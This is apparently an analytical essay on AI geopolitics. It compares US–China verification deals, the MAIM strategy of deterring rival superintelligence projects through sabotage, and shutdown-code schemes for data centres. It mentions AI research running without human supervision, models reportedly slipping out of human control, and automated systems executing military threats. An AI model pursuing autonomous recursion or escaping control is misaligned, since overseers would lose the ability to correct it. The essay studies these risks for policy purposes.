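*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives two reasons to prefer more chips to new algorithms. Guards can protect a data centre, but new algorithms leak to hidden projects. Extra compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as having a model reason in ordinary language that people can read. If the deal failed, the countries would destroy the new data centres and go back to smaller reserves, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

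Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the plan, accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious threat, verification is reliable and the destruction would really happen. Those are big assumptions while the verification equipment is still at the pilot stage. Freezing the number of chips seems a safer way to start, unless hidden projects prove more dangerous than a collapse.

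MIRI's agreement has a milder form of the same problem, because it would leave existing chips intact, and a country could seize the ones on its territory and start training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might give the world a decade or more to respond to such a breakout. They chose to keep both so that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspectors and the threat of enforcement to prevent a breakout.

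### Where governments stand

Neither proposal has the backing of the governments it needs. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the United States and China were not worried enough to agree to a halt. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance read the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, but American policy has focused on staying ahead, most recently with the November 2026 moves against Chinese developers.

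China's official language on the danger has become stronger. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reported that, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, no outlet of such authority had used stronger words about this risk. ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026) reported that the country's economic planning agency had promised on 3 November to speed up AI laws and set safety standards covering AI systems from development to retirement. The promised measures are domestic, and a government that takes the danger seriously may still refuse to admit foreign inspectors.

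Many other governments back a weaker form of cooperation, the Finnish-Norwegian proposal for a new institution. It could give them a place to negotiate but would not limit what anyone builds.

The gap between the two main powers makes a deal harder. The leader has more to lose from a pause and the country behind has more to gain, as the AI Futures Project points out in its reply. Forethought worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in compute and algorithms, leaving it well placed to win if the deal collapsed. But China may not think it needs a pause to compete. The critic of *AI 2040* notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, and it may expect these strengths to matter more than a few months' delay in AI.

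Governments could prepare for an agreement without settling these differences. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with steps that build confidence, such as greater openness, and adding limits later. Baker and colleagues recommend paying for research, running pilot schemes and inviting experts to try to defeat the equipment. The United States and China could each do this work at home, which would shorten the delay if a crisis suddenly made both want a deal.

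## Deterring a rival project by threatening to disable it

A country that has no agreement with its rivals, or suspects one of them of cheating, can threaten to disable the rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based a strategy on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They call the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

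The argument for this kind of deterrence is that a country with the only superintelligence might invent weapons or defences that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. No promise of peaceful use would reassure those rivals, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every country expects sabotage, a bid for dominance looks like a waste of money, and no country makes one.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur can stay anonymous, because the project fails whoever is responsible.

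The threat works only if rivals can find the project, recognise when it becomes dangerous, disable it, and keep the attack from turning into a war.

### Finding the target

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. This is true of the leading companies' sites, but a hidden project could be much smaller. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo described the AI Futures Project's story of a covert Chinese project. In that story, the chips sit beneath a hydroelectric power station.

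A country that can't find a project could attack its supplies instead. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. But this would do little harm to a project that already had its chips, and it would hurt every other developer, possibly including developers in the attacker's own country.

When a well-known company hides a powerful internal model, its rivals know where to attack but not when.

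### Recognising the threshold

The main red line in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. Research in which AI only assists people doesn't cross it. In late 2026, the leading companies are somewhere between the two, and outsiders would not be able to see when human supervision ended. Even METR, which had staff inside Anthropic, could not say for certain whether the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

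Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. David Abecassis makes a related criticism in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, comparing the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. He also argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond.

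Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. That might be long enough to stop a project rivals were already watching, but the five secret weapons programmes discussed earlier stayed hidden for two to seventeen years.

They also argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently destructive", and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But the example doesn't show how to detect a violation that is less obvious than a blackout. A company can hand its research over to AI without any change visible from outside the building. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that transparency and inspections could support earlier red lines with more room for error, but inspectors would have to know about a project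 before they could check it.

### Disabling the project

An attacker could start with covert sabotage, such as altering code so that training runs fail. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, lists the more forceful options as cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on chips or power supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja think covert sabotage is realistic because most AI companies have lax security, and improving it would take time and money they need to compete.

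Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), question how vulnerable a well-funded, government-backed project would be. If such projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want countries to avoid strengthening their defences in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But a company that is vulnerable to foreign sabotage may also be vulnerable to theft, and a stolen model could be used to start another hidden project.

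Even a successful attack may come too late, because copies of a finished model could survive elsewhere. The attack would still delay the owner, who would need other chips to run a copy but would not have to train the model again.

### How secrecy removes the deterrent

Suppose country A is considering a bid for dominance. Success is worth 100 to A, and being stopped costs it 100 in lost investment, sanctions and damage. Not trying is worth 0. If q is the chance that its rival, B, stops the project, the expected value of trying is

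100(1 − q) − 100q

A should hold back if q is above 50 percent. To stop the project, B has to detect it in time and then carry out an attack that works, so q is the product of those two chances:

| A's project | B detects it in time | B attacks and succeeds | B stops it (q) | Expected value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 95% | 80% | 76% | −52 |
| Hidden | 40% | 80% | 32% | +36 |
| Visible, with copies of the model elsewhere | 95% | 30% | 29% | +43 |

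B's weapons are equally good in the first two rows, but A goes ahead when the project is hidden. To deter A with those weapons, B would need at least a 62.5 percent chance of detecting the project. In the third row, B almost always detects the project but usually can't undo it.

The result also depends on how much A loses if B stops it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a country that halts its own programme loses essentially the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, being stopped in the example would be no worse for A than holding back, and even a 99 percent chance of failure would not deter it. Abecassis similarly doubts that the losses from sabotage would be enough to deter a determined rival.

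Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a country that continues its project. The country has to spend money on defences instead of research. Its rivals can escalate in steps to show how seriously they take the matter, and if it still refuses to negotiate, they have good evidence of its intentions. All this is plausible for a project that everyone can see. A hidden project also has to spend money, on concealment, but its rivals can't respond to a project they don't know about.

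### How a false alarm could start a conflict

Suppose B's monitors raise an alarm. In the earlier monitoring example, an alarm meant about a 30 percent chance of a real project. B would lose 100 if A achieved dominance. If B attacked, it would lose 20 through retaliation and lost trade, and the attack would stop a real project 80 percent of the time.

- If B waits, its expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30.
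- If B attacks, its expected loss is 20 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 26.

B does better by attacking, even though there is a 70 percent chance that A has no such project. In that case, A would see the attack as unprovoked and might well retaliate.

If A has nuclear weapons, an attack might cause B a loss of 40 instead of 20. Attacking would then have an expected loss of 46, so B would wait. This prevents a war over a false alarm, but a real project could also set off an alarm and still go ahead. B could look for independent evidence first, though A might finish in the meantime. If the evidence raised B's estimate of the chance of a real project to 77 percent, attacking would again be better, with an expected loss of 55 compared with 77 for waiting.

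The US military came close to acting on a false alarm in the spring of 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. But according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an analyst who prepared the report with the help of AI had misidentified the cargo. A boarding party can inspect a ship's cargo, but it is much harder to establish whether a data centre is running a forbidden experiment, and a missile strike would destroy the evidence.

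AI may also make it harder for governments to judge whether they would win a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so two countries may both expect to win. One of them may also enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already broken into its computers.

Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence might lead countries to attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold adds that rivals' progress is hard to observe and may come in sudden jumps. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both points but blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that without any strategy, frightened countries might still attack each other, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. MAIM at least includes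 talks about red lines, a known sequence of escalation and, in its more developed forms, verification.

This is a fair defence of the talks and the verification, but a weaker one of the threat itself. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they understand what superintelligence could do. If that happens, a leader with a doubtful intelligence report will find an attack easier to justify. The danger of the threat therefore depends largely on whether inspections begin before sabotage becomes normal. But Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat has to come first, because governments won't rush to admit inspectors without a strong reason.

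### Alternatives to sabotage

Some researchers would rather give rivals less reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use an AI advantage to trample other countries. Even a modest increase in those countries' confidence in US restraint could be enough to prevent a war. A secret programme would undermine this effort, because a government can't reassure rivals about a project it denies having, and they would trust it less if they found out.

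Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take up resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes.

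Resilience has an advantage against hidden projects, because a country can repair its software and protect its submarines without knowing who might attack them. But it conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Whether resilience would be enough depends on how large an advantage superintelligence gives. The political scientist James Fearon, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is wrong, a country may be unable to withstand a rival's breakthrough.

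### Vulnerability by agreement

The AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China includes a related threat, "mutually assured compute destruction". Under MAIM, countries exploit whatever weaknesses they find in each other's projects, but under this deal they would deliberately create weaknesses so that each could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began.

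Kokotajlo recommends combining two methods. Chips in new American data centres would need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and chips in new Chinese data centres would need them from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country within American reach, such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could send troops to seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before the troops could take them. Destroying the chips would do enormous economic damage, but would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

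The arrangement would solve several of MAIM's problems. Both sides would know where the targets are and have the means to disable them. Companies would publish records of their research as it happened, so rivals could notice a violation quickly. Neither side would have to bomb the other's territory.

Forethought doubts that the arrangement would work fast enough. Data centres take years to build, but the intelligence explosion that followed might take days, and the violator could copy its model and methods to another site before losing its chips. It might also disable the shutdown codes in advance and fly in troops to defend its data centres. A third power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe placed some of its data centres near the United States and the rest near China, neither country could stop Europe without the other.

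Forethought worries most about whether anyone would carry out the threat. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but here it could stop a country from punishing a violation, because that country would expect to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, or the violator could soon rebuild. By then, chip factories and robots might make up most of the economy on both sides.

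China would have another reason to hesitate, because carrying out the threat would take it from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. In the scenario, China has 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. Both also keep reserves that are safe from destruction, but these are in proportion to their shares before the deal, when China had 8 percent and the United States had 80 percent.

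In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo replied that the severe damage is deliberate, because nobody should destroy the world's data centres over a tariff, but a country would accept it to avoid losing its independence or its people. Kokotajlo conceded that governments might back down if a rival's plan would probably turn out fine, but thought that even this would be safer than the present race, since everyone would have had years to examine the evidence.

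That still allows a great deal of risk. If a country put its loss from destroying the data centres at 30 and its loss from a catastrophe at 100, it would let its rival go ahead despite a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, because the expected loss would be only 25. It might also misjudge the chance, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also create a situation close to the one in Critch's story, where two automated systems start a war because one malfunctions.

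Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia, which would host the data centres, as convenient locations instead of governments with their own interests, and that vulnerability doesn't always produce stability. Kokotajlo thinks some countries would welcome the data centres because hosting them would bring money and influence. But a host could use that influence to demand concessions from both sides, or threaten the data centres for its own reasons.

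None of these measures would constrain a hidden project, which would not put its chips in Mongolia or accept shutdown codes, so the plan relies on keeping the open projects ahead. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects a hidden project to reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest data centres to do so in months, and should therefore see an unrestricted race as even more dangerous.

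But carrying out the threat would weaken the open projects and leave the hidden one untouched. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e would have 0.25 percent of the world's compute in 2029, as the scenario assumes it. If the world's compute then grew 100-fold, the project's share would fall to 0.0025 percent. If the two sides then destroyed each other's new data centres and fell back on reserves about as large as the 2029 total, its share would return to about 0.25 percent. A government with a secret project would therefore have less to fear from the deal's collapse than one without.
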